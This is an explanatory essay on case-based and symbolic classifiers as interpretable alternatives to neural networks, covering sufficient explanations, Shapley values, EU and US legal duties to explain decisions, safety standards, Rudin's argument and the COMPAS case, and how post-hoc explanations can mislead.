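# Case-based and symbolic classifiers as explainable alternatives to neural networks where safety is at stake

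## Opaque classifiers, explanations and audits

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it may label a skin lesion "benign" or "malignant", or a loan application "approve" or "decline". Many current classifiers are neural networks, whose calculations no one can follow from start to finish. Case-based and symbolic classifiers are alternatives that reach a label in a way a person can check. A case-based classifier compares the input with past cases that have known outcomes, and a symbolic classifier applies rules, point scores or logic. These alternatives matter most in medicine, criminal justice, credit, industrial control and security, where a wrong label can harm someone and an outsider may have to find out how the classifier reached it, sometimes because the law requires it.

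A classifier receives its input as a list of features, each with a value, such as age 43, two missed payments and no guarantor. It is a function that assigns a class to every possible combination of feature values. Marques-Silva (2022), in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, gives a small example that sorts animals into dolphins and others by four features (gills, teeth, beak and length). It applies four rules in order: an animal with gills is not a dolphin; otherwise, one with many teeth is; otherwise, one of length 4 is not; and any other animal is a dolphin. The features allow 24 combinations, so a table of 24 rows describes the classifier completely, and someone who had the table would hardly need explanations. With thirty yes-or-no features, the table would have more than a billion rows.

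People can write such rules by hand, but more often a learning algorithm derives the classifier from training data, a collection of past inputs with the right label attached to each. Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023), in *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, write the quantity that training tries to make small as an average over the n training examples:

L(θ) = (1/n) · Σ loss(xⱼ, yⱼ, θ)

Here xⱼ is an input, yⱼ is its label, the loss is a penalty for a poor answer, and θ is the set of weights, the numbers that the algorithm can adjust. Developers then measure the error rate, the share of wrong labels, on examples that they kept out of training, because a model can do well on its training data by memorising it. The error rate is an average, so a rate of 5 per cent does not identify which decisions are wrong.

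A neural network's weights are arranged in layers. In the simple kind of network that Marques-Silva describes, each layer multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by a table of weights, replaces negative results with zero and passes the results on. Each layer thus turns the input into a vector, or list of numbers, and the space of all such vectors is called a latent space. The network's later layers treat inputs as similar if their vectors are close together in this space. Poché and colleagues credit Caruana and colleagues with proposing to measure the similarity of two inputs by the distance between their vectors in the last hidden layer. Several case-based methods depend on this measure.

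Anyone with access can print out the weights, millions of them in a large network. They are no use as reasons, because what one weight contributes to a decision depends on the numbers arriving from everywhere else. Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026), in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, add a further obstacle, which researchers call superposition. Training pushes a network to represent more properties than it has neurons, so a single neuron takes part in encoding several unrelated things, and any one thing is spread over many neurons. Their contrast is with an additive model, whose output is a plain sum of one curve per feature:

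y = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

In that sum the contribution of age is f(age), whatever the other features are. Nothing in an ordinary neural network corresponds to it.

A classifier can be opaque because it is too complex for people to understand. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, points out that it can also be opaque because it is proprietary, since a company may keep secret even a formula that a schoolchild could follow. The two kinds of opacity look the same to the person affected by a decision, but they need different remedies. Publishing the classifier would end the secrecy but would do very little to make a deep network understandable.

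### Interpretable models, post-hoc explanations and faithfulness

An interpretable model is one whose computation a person can follow. Rudin describes such models as constrained. A developer might require that the model use few features, that it be a sum, or that predicted risk never fall as a certain measurement rises. She doubts that one definition could serve every field. Post-hoc methods leave an opaque classifier unchanged and explain its decisions afterwards. Often the explanation is a second, simpler model fitted to imitate the classifier's outputs. For images, it is commonly a heat map of the pixels that mattered. Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions call for interpretable models, largely because post-hoc explanations may be inaccurate.

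An explanation is faithful if it describes what the model computed, and plausible if it convinces people. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) criticize researchers for often conflating the two. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), distinguishes faithfulness from the correctness of the decision. An explanation can misdescribe how the system reached a correct label or accurately describe how it reached a wrong one, and the latter is more valuable to someone looking for faults.

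Rudin gives an example of an explanation that is plausible but false. Suppose a model predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested again using only age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race in the data. An analyst who fits a second model to the outputs may well obtain the rule "this person is predicted to be arrested because they are black", and the rule may match the first model's predictions quite closely. But the rule misdescribes the first model, because changing a person's race while keeping their age and criminal history the same would not change the prediction. The model might still be unfair, since its errors or its burdens could fall mainly on one group, but this could not be fixed by removing race from the inputs, because race is not one of them.

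Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who receives a prediction of this sort with an explanation and assumes that the explanation describes how the model works. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Testing whether users do better with explanations than without them can't detect this problem. In their fictional example, a system highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights have no connection with the computation.

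There is no settled way to establish that an explanation is faithful. Researchers delete the supposedly important words and see whether the output changes, or check that similar inputs get similar explanations, but each test relies on its own assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validation as an open problem, because the tests are proxies and their results can vary across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg expect that no explanation of a complex network will ever be strictly faithful and would rather ask how faithful it is, and for which inputs. They also warn against exempting models labelled "inherently interpretable" from this scrutiny. Researchers had applied that label to attention, the weights by which a language network mixes information from different words, until later experiments cast doubt on it. The same caution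 applies to any method that includes a neural network.

### Sufficient explanations

One property of explanations does have an exact definition. A set of features is a sufficient explanation of a decision if every input that agrees with this one on those features receives the same label. Write f for the classifier, v for the input in question and S for the chosen set of features. Then S is sufficient when

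for every input x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in S, then f(x) = f(v).

Suppose a lender approves applicants who have both a steady income and a clean payment record, or who have a guarantor. These three yes-or-no features give eight possible kinds of applicant.

| Steady income | Clean record | Guarantor | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | approve |
| yes | yes | no | approve |
| yes | no | yes | approve |
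| yes | no | no | decline |
| no | yes | yes | approve |
| no | yes | no | decline |
| no | no | yes | approve |
| no | no | no | decline |

The applicant in the second row has income and record but no guarantor. Only the first two rows have "yes" for both income and record, and both are approvals, so {income, record} is sufficient. Neither feature can be dropped, because without the record the fourth row would also match, and without the income the sixth would, and both are refusals. The applicant in the first row has all three features, so {guarantor} and {income, record} are each sufficient. Two explainers could therefore give different answers about the same decision and both be correct.

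*From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) defines an abductive explanation as a set of features that is sufficient to determine the classifier's label and contains no smaller sufficient set. The second condition is needed because the complete list of an applicant's features is always sufficient but useless as an explanation. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) describes the usual way to find an abductive explanation, which starts with all the features and tries removing each in turn. After each removal, an automated solver searches for an input that has the same values for the remaining features but gets a different label. If the solver finds one, the feature is put back; otherwise it stays out. Marques-Silva notes that testing one feature at a time is enough, because adding features to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient.

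More popular explanations can be judged by this standard. A feature's Shapley value, a measure from game theory, is the change in the model's mean output when that feature's value becomes known, averaged over all possible orders of revealing the features. The lender's applicant in the sixth row has a clean record but neither income nor guarantor. The missing income and missing guarantor together guarantee the refusal, and the record has no part in any minimal sufficient explanation. With approval counted as 1, refusal as 0 and all eight applicants equally likely, the Shapley values are −7/24 for income, −10/24 for guarantor and +2/24 for the record, so even the record gets a nonzero score. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) shows that a feature with no bearing on a prediction can even outrank one that has some. Shapley values measure how much each fact moves the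 average output, which is different from identifying the facts that settled the case.

The same standard is awkward for interpretable models. Marques-Silva examines a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no tests, for finished games of noughts and crosses. One path tests five squares, but crosses in two of them, the top right and the bottom right, guarantee the tree's output, so the other three conditions are superfluous. The number of superfluous conditions can grow without limit as the number of features grows, and he concludes that trees and rule lists need explaining as well. This seems right if a path is meant to give the shortest reason for a decision. A tree still has the other merit that anyone can follow its tests and arrive at the same leaf.

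The definition of a sufficient explanation covers every combination of feature values, including combinations that no real applicant could have, which can make explanations longer than necessary. It also assumes that inputs have a fixed list of features. Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations*, prove that a sufficient explanation always exists for inputs of constant size, such as table rows or images of one resolution, but may not exist for text or molecules when the explanation has to be a piece of the input. For example, the positive review "great" is contained in the negative review "not great", so even the whole text of the first review does not guarantee its label. The researchers found such pairs in nine of the ten datasets of molecules, proteins, peptides and reviews they searched. In MUTAG, a collection of molecules labelled by whether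 they cause mutations, 14 per cent of the molecules are contained in a larger molecule with the opposite label.

### What an auditor may want to do

In an audit, someone other than the developer checks how a decision was made and whether it was acceptable. Researchers disagree about how much access the auditor needs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) sets the minimum at black-box access, the right to submit inputs and observe outputs, with further access depending on the circumstances. Casper, Bucknall and Chan (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, want auditors to have the weights as well, along with "outside-the-box" access (code, documentation, training data and the developer's internal test results). The two positions are closer than their titles suggest. What an auditor needs to see depends on the purpose of the audit.

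One audit task is to recompute a single decision. With black-box access, an auditor can resubmit the input and check that the classifier returns the same label. With a neural network's weights, the auditor can rerun the arithmetic but still has no reason for the label. With a point score, the auditor can add up the points on paper and may notice that a clerk typed the wrong age.

An auditor may also want to find the past examples on which a decision rests. If a label depends on three earlier patients, for example, and one of their records is wrong, the auditor has reason to doubt the label. Finding these examples requires access to the training data and a method that keeps some link from each decision to particular examples.

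A user may also want to predict the model's behaviour on other inputs, such as whether the lender would have refused the same person with a guarantor, or whether the next applicant with this record will get the same answer. Queries can test such cases one by one, while a sufficient explanation holds for every input that shares the listed facts. Its counterpart, the contrastive explanation, is a smallest set of features whose change could flip the label. For the lender's applicant in the second row, losing the clean record would be enough to flip it.

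Lastly, an auditor needs to learn when not to trust the model. Phillips and colleagues call this the system's knowledge limits. In their example, a bird species classifier that receives a picture of an apple should report that it finds no bird. An input of the right kind can also be too uncertain to label. Sufficient explanations are little help here because, as *Beyond Explaining Predictions* notes, they guarantee only the predicted class, so two inputs under the same explanation can receive the same label with very different confidence.

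Four families of methods try to meet these needs. Retrieval methods store past problems and their outcomes in a case base and label a new input using the most similar cases. Prototype networks compare the input in latent space with a small number of stored vectors, usually taken from training examples. Rule lists, small trees, point scores and additive models keep the whole computation simple enough to show on a page or in a few charts. Concept-based methods use a neural network to detect properties that people have names for, such as "irregular margin" in a scan, and then apply logical rules to the detected properties.

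## What law and safety standards ask of an explanation

Whether the law requires a developer to use one of these methods depends on the wording of a few texts. In the European Union, the AI Act regulates AI systems, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives rights to people whose data a company processes. American lenders must give reasons when they refuse credit. Engineers who build safety functions for factories, cars and aircraft follow technical standards.

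### Duties under the AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act puts most of its duties on "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because they are used in areas listed in Annex III, which include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure (National Law Review). Others are high-risk because they belong to products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices, toys and lifts (Reed Smith, *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*).

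The duties for Annex III uses were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready in time. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the start to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, and if one unit was sold in time, later units of the same model are exempt too. Among exempt systems, only those intended for public authorities must eventually comply, by 2 August 2030. A private bank could therefore keep using a credit model from early 2027 indefinitely without coming under these duties, as long as it left the model unchanged.

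The EU AI Act's record-keeping rule (European Commission, *Article 12*) requires high-risk systems to log events automatically throughout their life. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use, but they need not contain the reason for any decision. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list, the log must also record which reference database the system searched and which input produced a match, so an auditor could trace the match to a stored record. The article does not require this detail for a loan refusal. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that logs of inputs, outputs and errors fall short even of the article's own aims, because many failures arise in how people delegate to a system, oversee it and correct it.

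Article 13 sets out the duties of the provider, which develops the system, to the deployer, the organisation that uses it. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the system must be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's accuracy, the circumstances that could reduce that accuracy and, "where applicable", the system's technical capability to provide information relevant to explaining its output. A provider whose system lacks this capability might read "where applicable" as permission to omit the item, but the general duty of transparency would still apply.

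The European Commission's *Article 14* page covers human oversight. The people in charge must be able to notice malfunctions, stay aware of their tendency to rely too much on the output, interpret it correctly and override it. For interpretation, the article gives the available "interpretation tools and methods" as an example of what to take into account. That wording fits a separate explanation tool at least as well as an interpretable model.

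The Act doesn't set lighter requirements for symbolic methods. A rule list that an algorithm learned from credit data would carry the same duties as a neural network doing the same job. The Omnibus also adds a code for symbolic AI and expert systems to the list that independent assessors use to describe their competence. But a recital of the Act excludes systems that only execute rules written by people, though the line between those and expert systems isn't sharp.

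### The right to an explanation

The fullest judicial account of what an explanation must contain comes from a dispute over a phone contract. An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit company Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy. The company later told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the information it sent her, including a score, showed very good credit standing. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that she had not received enough information to understand her score. The company gave her nothing further, but the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, refused to do so, and CK sued again.

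The Vienna court appointed an expert, who listed what CK should receive: her data, the mathematical formula, the value she got for each factor, and the intervals within which different data get the same value. This nearly describes a point score. The expert also wanted her to have a list of scores the company had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer. The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) what the GDPR requires.

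In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU interpreted a provision that entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. It held that they have a right to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, and the complexity of the computation does not excuse the company from explaining it. The court suggested that for a credit profile, it might be enough to tell the person to what extent different data would have led to a different result.

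The words "actually applied" mean that the explanation must be faithful to the calculation used, as well as clear. The CJEU held that if the assessment behind the refusal differed from the "equal weighting" that the company described to CK, the company must explain how it reached the real result.

Dun & Bradstreet had also claimed trade secrecy, and Austrian law generally denied access when it would compromise a business secret. The court rejected this general exclusion. A company that believes the information contains a trade secret or other people's personal data must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the applicant may see. An official could therefore audit a formula that the applicant never sees.

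The GDPR provision covers decisions based solely on automated processing. The CJEU had already read that condition broadly in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment. According to *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, by the law firm Arthur Cox, the court held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The AI Act goes further, because the right set out on the European Commission's *Article 86* page applies when a deployer takes a decision on the basis of a high-risk system's output, even if a human makes that decision. If the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, that person can demand clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

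Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, and only where EU law does not already provide the same right. In an opinion piece, AlgoSoc expects these two restrictions to limit the article's practical effect. The article also excludes safety components of critical infrastructure, such as those in electricity and water supply. The Omnibus postponed Articles 12 to 14 but not Article 86, which still applies from the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026. However, the classification rules on which Article 86 depends start later, and the exemption for older systems covers the whole Act, so the right will most likely have little or nothing to apply to before December 2027.

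### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American law imposes an older and narrower duty. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific principal reasons, or tell them they can ask for those reasons. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. The official commentary on Regulation B requires the reasons to describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored, but they need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

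The commentary also suggests ways of choosing the reasons. A lender may compare the applicant's points on each factor in the score with the average for people who only just passed, and give the factors with the largest shortfalls as the reasons. For example, if an applicant got 10 points for payment history where those people averaged 40, and 25 for income where they averaged 30, payment history would come first. The lender may use another method if it gives substantially similar results.

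This procedure works for any model that adds up points for separate factors. A neural network has no such points, so a lender has to estimate each factor's contribution afterwards, for instance with Shapley values. In circulars from 2022 and 2023, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, took the position that a lender may not use an algorithm so complex that the lender cannot give specific and accurate reasons, and that choosing the nearest item on a sample form is no substitute. Regulators can withdraw guidance quickly, and the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025. But the duty to state specific reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B, so withdrawing both circulars would not remove it.

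### Functional safety

Functional safety is the branch of engineering concerned with protective functions, such as closing a valve in a chemical plant when the pressure rises. Its basic standard, IEC 61508, grades these functions by safety integrity level, from 1 to 4. For a function in continuous use, level 1 means fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour and level 4 fewer than 10⁻⁸, or one in more than 11,000 years. Testing alone can hardly demonstrate such rates for software, so the standard prescribes how engineers develop it, including that they trace each safety requirement through the design and code to a test.

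A learned classifier cannot be traced to its requirements in this way, because no engineer wrote the rule it follows and no single weight corresponds to a requirement. In the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, the software tables mark the use of artificial intelligence for fault correction as "not recommended" at safety integrity levels 2 to 4. Developers may still use the technique if they justify it to the assessor.

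ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, is more accommodating and contains guidance but no requirements. It sorts AI technology by whether engineers can develop and review it under existing safety standards, can do so only with additional methods, or have no known way of doing so. A short decision tree would presumably be more likely than a deep network to fall under existing standards, because an engineer can compare every branch with the requirements. The report discusses explainability as one of several properties, and also describes designs in which a conventional supervisor keeps the AI component's behaviour within safe limits. The component can then stay opaque, because the safety case depends largely on the supervisor.

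In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles. It requires developers to argue, with evidence, that the remaining risk from the AI component's errors is acceptable. Explanations can supply some of that evidence, but developers can still use neural networks.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) gives explanations a larger role. Its March 2024 concept paper distinguishes the explanations that developers and accident investigators need from those that pilots or controllers need during operation. The latter must also arrive in time to be useful. The concept paper is guidance, but in November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on its first regulatory proposal for AI, NPA 2025-07.

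The Omnibus connects this engineering work to the AI Act. The amended aviation law requires rules on AI safety components to take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Articles 12 to 14. The Omnibus removes machinery from the Act's direct regime, and the European Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules by 2 August 2028. The Omnibus also narrows what counts as a safety function. The provider must intend the system to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, so a system that only optimises performance does not qualify.

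### Whether these texts require an interpretable model

None of these texts limits developers to interpretable models, and some could accept a post-hoc explanation as it stands. *Transparency and Provision of Information*, the appliedAI Institute's guide for engineers, treats explainability techniques as a way to meet Article 13. On that reading, a neural network with an explanation tool complies. Article 13 can also be read more strictly, because its general duty is not qualified by "where applicable" and a deployer cannot really interpret an output if the explanation is misleading, as post-hoc explanations can be. The courts are unlikely to settle which reading is right before the duties begin to apply.

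Article 86 looks easier to satisfy because it covers the system's role and the main elements of the decision, and does not mention the computation. But according to a recital reproduced on Springlex, an unofficial online copy of the Act, the explanation should also give people a basis for exercising their rights. A court might conclude that a false explanation gives them no such basis, and adopt the "actually applied" test that the CJEU uses under the GDPR.

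Under the GDPR itself, the answer depends on the kind of post-hoc explanation. Suppose a lender tells an applicant that it would have approved the loan if she had had a guarantor. Anyone who can run the classifier on chosen inputs can check this, however opaque the classifier is. The CJEU appeared to favour explanations of this kind when it suggested varying the data, but it left the Vienna court to decide whether one would be sufficient. A second model that only imitates the first is a much weaker explanation. Rudin's false rule about race, for instance, could match many of the outputs and still misstate the procedure actually applied.

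An interpretable model would not automatically satisfy the GDPR either. The court's objection to complex formulas and step-by-step descriptions would also apply to a lender that sent applicants a long list of rules or an additive formula with forty curves. The lender would still have to write a short explanation, but it could base this on an accurate description of the model.

The American duty is harder to meet with post-hoc methods, because the lender must name the principal reasons in the notice and cannot instead give one change that would have helped. A lender that ranked its reasons by Shapley values could cite a fact that had nothing to do with the refusal, because of the flaw that Marques-Silva and Huang found in those values. Lenders who use an additive score avoid this risk, since they can report the same points that produced the decision.

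In functional safety, a post-hoc explanation of individual outputs cannot make up for the missing traceability from requirements to code. It explains decisions the classifier has already made, while the assessor needs assurance about inputs the classifier has not yet seen. An interpretable model makes it more feasible to review how the classifier would handle those inputs, but a readable tree learned from bad data can still make unsafe decisions.

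## The argument for building an interpretable model instead of explaining an opaque one

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that developers should build interpretable models for high-stakes decisions, although no law examined so far requires it. An explanation that reproduced everything an opaque model does would make the model unnecessary. Any other explanation is wrong for some inputs, and the people who rely on it don't know which ones. She adds that for structured data, meaning tables of meaningful features such as age or missed payments, an equally accurate interpretable model often exists. In those cases, a developer who chooses the opaque model gains no accuracy and has to rely on explanations that may be wrong.

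### Rudin's premises

A perfect explanation could replace the model only if it were itself a model that covered all inputs. Suppose a lender's network approves exactly the applicants that a list of five rules would approve. The lender could switch off the network, apply the rules and make the same decisions. A sufficient explanation of a single decision, such as {income, record}, is exactly right about the applicants it covers but gives no label for anyone else, so it could not replace the network.

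Rudin gives the example of explaining an opaque model with a second model that agrees with it on 90 per cent of inputs. One explanation in ten is then wrong, and an affected person can't tell whether theirs is. She concludes that people can trust neither the explanation nor the opaque model. The conclusion about the opaque model is too strong, since developers can measure its error rate without explaining its predictions. But the 90 per cent figure may overstate how good the explanation is. It counts only matching labels, and an explanation can match those for the wrong reasons, as in Rudin's example of a false rule about race.

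An explanation can also be accurate but contain too little to be useful. Rudin shows two heat maps, also called saliency maps, for one photograph of a dog. One explains the label "Siberian husky" and the other "transverse flute", yet they look essentially the same. Researchers usually publish only the map for the correct label, and readers could easily take it as evidence that the network recognised the dog.

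Rudin bases her claim about accuracy partly on experience. She worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records that went back to the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent in performance. The team gained much more from being able to interpret its models, because this exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data had arisen. Rudin writes that she has yet to find a high-stakes application in healthcare, criminal justice, energy or finance that needs a fully opaque model. Comparisons across many datasets test her claims better than one researcher's experience does.

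Rudin proposes two rules that regulators could adopt. The stronger one would ban opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker one would only require organisations that introduce an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

### The COMPAS case

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate the risk that someone will be arrested again. Staff complete a questionnaire, and Northpointe's secret formula turns the answers into a score from 1 to 10. Rudin reports that three rules based on age, sex and prior offences, which the CORELS algorithm learned from data, have error rates similar to those of COMPAS in Broward County, Florida.

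She also uses COMPAS to illustrate the risk of typing errors. The questionnaire has more than 130 items. If staff mistype each item with a probability of 1 per cent, independently of the others, the chance that a form contains at least one error is

1 − 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 0.73

If each item has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error among three items is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3 per cent. Most of the questionnaire, however, has no effect on the risk scores. equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, a reply to a different study, objects that the great majority of the 137 items are "needs factors", not predictors of risk. *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) accepts that the score for violent crime depends on at most 26 of them. The chance of at least one error among 26 items is 1 − 0.99²⁶,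 or about 23 per cent. That is still high for a form that can keep someone in prison, although some of those errors would be too small to change the score.

*The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) describes the case of Glenn Rodríguez, who lost his chance of parole because of a miscalculated COMPAS score. He noticed the mistake on his form only afterwards, and he could not show that it had affected his score because he did not have the formula. A simple formula does not prevent mistakes. In California, someone entered a defendant's criminal history incorrectly into a very simple scoring system, and the defendant, free before his trial, murdered a bystander. But when the formula is public, anyone who finds an error can recompute the score.

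The news organisation ProPublica did the best-known study of COMPAS without access to its formula. In 2016 it reported that COMPAS was biased against black defendants, and *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes its methods. As part of its evidence, ProPublica fitted a weighted sum (a regression) to the scores and found that race had a large weight even after allowing for age, sex and criminal history. It took this to mean that being black led to a higher score.

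When Rudin and colleagues repeated the regression, race again had a large weight, but they rejected ProPublica's conclusion because the regression assumed a straight-line effect of age. To test this assumption, they looked at the people with the lowest scores at each age. Most of these people had no criminal history, so age should account for nearly all of their score. Their scores fell on a curve that flattened with age, not on the straight line that a linear effect would produce. The researchers estimate that ten more years lower the raw score by 0.56 for someone in their early twenties but by only 0.21 for someone over fifty.

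A straight line fitted to the curve of COMPAS scores against age is too low at both ends, so it underestimates the scores of young defendants. Black defendants in the Broward data tended to be younger than white ones. A linear regression can therefore compensate for this error by giving weight to race, even if COMPAS doesn't use race.

Rudin and colleagues then subtracted their estimated age effect and tried to predict the rest of the score, with and without race. For the general score, adding race reduced the typical error of the best method only from 0.520 to 0.506. They infer that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after allowing for age and criminal history. Adding race did improve the predictions slightly in all eight comparisons. One possible reason is that they lacked the answers about work, education and drug use, which they suspected were correlated with race. They acknowledge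 that only the designers of COMPAS could confirm their reconstruction.

Rudin would call ProPublica's regression a summary of the scores rather than an explanation, because it did not describe how COMPAS computed them. This seems right, since a well-fitted regression could show that black defendants tended to get higher scores than white defendants of the same age and record, but not that the formula used race. ProPublica's regression also used the wrong age curve, so it was not a reliable summary. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, also concluded that ProPublica had failed to show racial bias in COMPAS.

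ProPublica also found that COMPAS made different kinds of errors at different rates for black and white defendants, and this finding does not rely on the regression. Rudin and colleagues reply that a score based on age alone would be just as "unfair" by that measure. The difference remains, and whether it is unjust depends on which definition of fairness one accepts. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, later found an important mistake in the datasets ProPublica built to study reoffending within two years. Many researchers have reused ProPublica's data, so accuracy comparisons between COMPAS and simple rules also need some caution.

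The company's manual gives a linear formula for the violence score, but in its response the company called this an informal description and said that transformations of the variables were beyond the manual's scope. Rudin and colleagues reasonably took this as a sign that age enters the score nonlinearly. The company also said that every agency using its tools has full access to the variables and scoring logic. Defendants in Wisconsin, however, receive a notice that the formula is proprietary.

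COMPAS is a better argument against secrecy than against complexity. Its owner describes the score as a logistic regression, essentially a weighted sum, and Rudin agrees that it would probably be interpretable if it were published. Publishing the formula would have shown whether it used race, so nobody would have had to build a new model to find out. It would also have helped judges, who are supposed to combine the score with the seriousness of the current charge because COMPAS leaves that out. Rudin suspects that many judges don't know about this omission.

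### Why an accurate simple model may exist

COMPAS is only one case, and Rudin needs a reason to expect the same elsewhere. Her reason is that a finite dataset rarely singles out one best model. The statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crime. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set of a class of models F as

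R(F, ε) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε }

Here L(f) is the average loss of model f on the training data, f* is the model in F with the lowest loss, and ε is a small margin. Suppose L is the error rate, the best model mislabels 20 per cent of the training examples, and ε is one percentage point. The Rashomon set then contains every model in F that mislabels at most 21 per cent of them.

Semenova and colleagues argue that a large Rashomon set is likely to contain a simple model. Suppose F contains 100,000 models, of which 1,000 are in the Rashomon set and 526 are simple. If the simple models were a random sample of F, the chance that none of them was in the Rashomon set would be about 0.99⁵²⁶, or 0.5%. If the Rashomon set had only 100 members, F would need 5,156 simple models for the chance to be that low.

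Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that simple models are not a random sample, so their later theorem instead uses distances between models, which measure how much their outputs differ. The theorem assumes that every model in the Rashomon set has a simple model within some distance δ of it. It also assumes that the loss is smooth, meaning that a small change in a model's outputs changes its loss only slightly. If the set is large enough to contain a ball of radius δ, the simple model closest to the centre of that ball must also be in the set. A larger set has room for more separate balls and so contains more simple models. To conclude that these models will also do well on new data, one must assume that the training examples are independent draws from the population where the model will be used.

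According to the paper, most of these conditions are hard to verify in practice. The size of the Rashomon set is also difficult to measure, but Semenova and colleagues suggest an indirect sign. If several very different algorithms perform about equally well on the same data without overfitting, the set may be large, and it is worth searching for an interpretable model.

Another difficulty is that "simple" in the theorem means belonging to a smaller class of models, and a model in that class could still be unreadable. The paper cites an approximation result for functions that, like decision trees, are constant within each of N regions. The guaranteed error falls in proportion to N^(−1/d), where d is the number of features. Halving it therefore takes 2^d times as many regions, or 8 times as many for three features and about a million for twenty. Real problems may need far fewer regions, but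 the argument is still much more convincing for tables with a few meaningful features than for images with thousands of pixels.

A large Rashomon set also lets developers choose among equally accurate models that rely on different features. Rudin welcomes this because experts can pick the model that makes most sense to them. A lender could also pick the model that looks most respectable, but if that model is interpretable, the reasons the lender publishes are at least the ones it uses to make decisions.

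### How post-hoc explanations fail

Some early evidence against post-hoc explanations came from tests of saliency maps. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and recomputed the maps. A map that reflects what the network learned should change when the weights are randomized. Some methods passed, but others, including guided backpropagation, produced nearly the same maps as before, largely because they traced the edges in the picture. Tests like this can rule out a bad method but can't show which of two plausible explanations is more correct.

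Even methods that pass such tests can leave their users a great deal of choice. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative settings, such as debugging, from adversarial ones, in which the giver and receiver of an explanation have opposing interests. For example, a bank that refuses a loan would prefer an explanation that the applicant cannot contest.

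Bordt and colleagues show that such a bank would not have to falsify anything. They applied four standard explanation methods to the same prediction by the same model, and the methods disagreed markedly about which features mattered. On a German credit dataset with 20 features, they found more than 100 counterfactual explanations for each person, each a set of changes that would have reversed the decision. All of these can be true, and the bank chooses which to send. This is a problem for the CJEU's suggestion of telling applicants how different data would have changed the result. An applicant who learns that larger savings would have got her the loan can verify this but may never learn that a different age would have too.

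The bank can also influence the explanation through its choice of classifier. On a diabetes dataset, a linear regression and a random forest, which combines many decision trees, agreed on 94 per cent of predictions, but SHAP, a popular method for estimating Shapley values, could explain the two models differently even when they made the same prediction. In the credit data, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for another. The explanation also depends on the reference data. In an artificial example with two groups of people, comparing a person with everyone instead of with their own group shifted almost all the importance from one feature to another.

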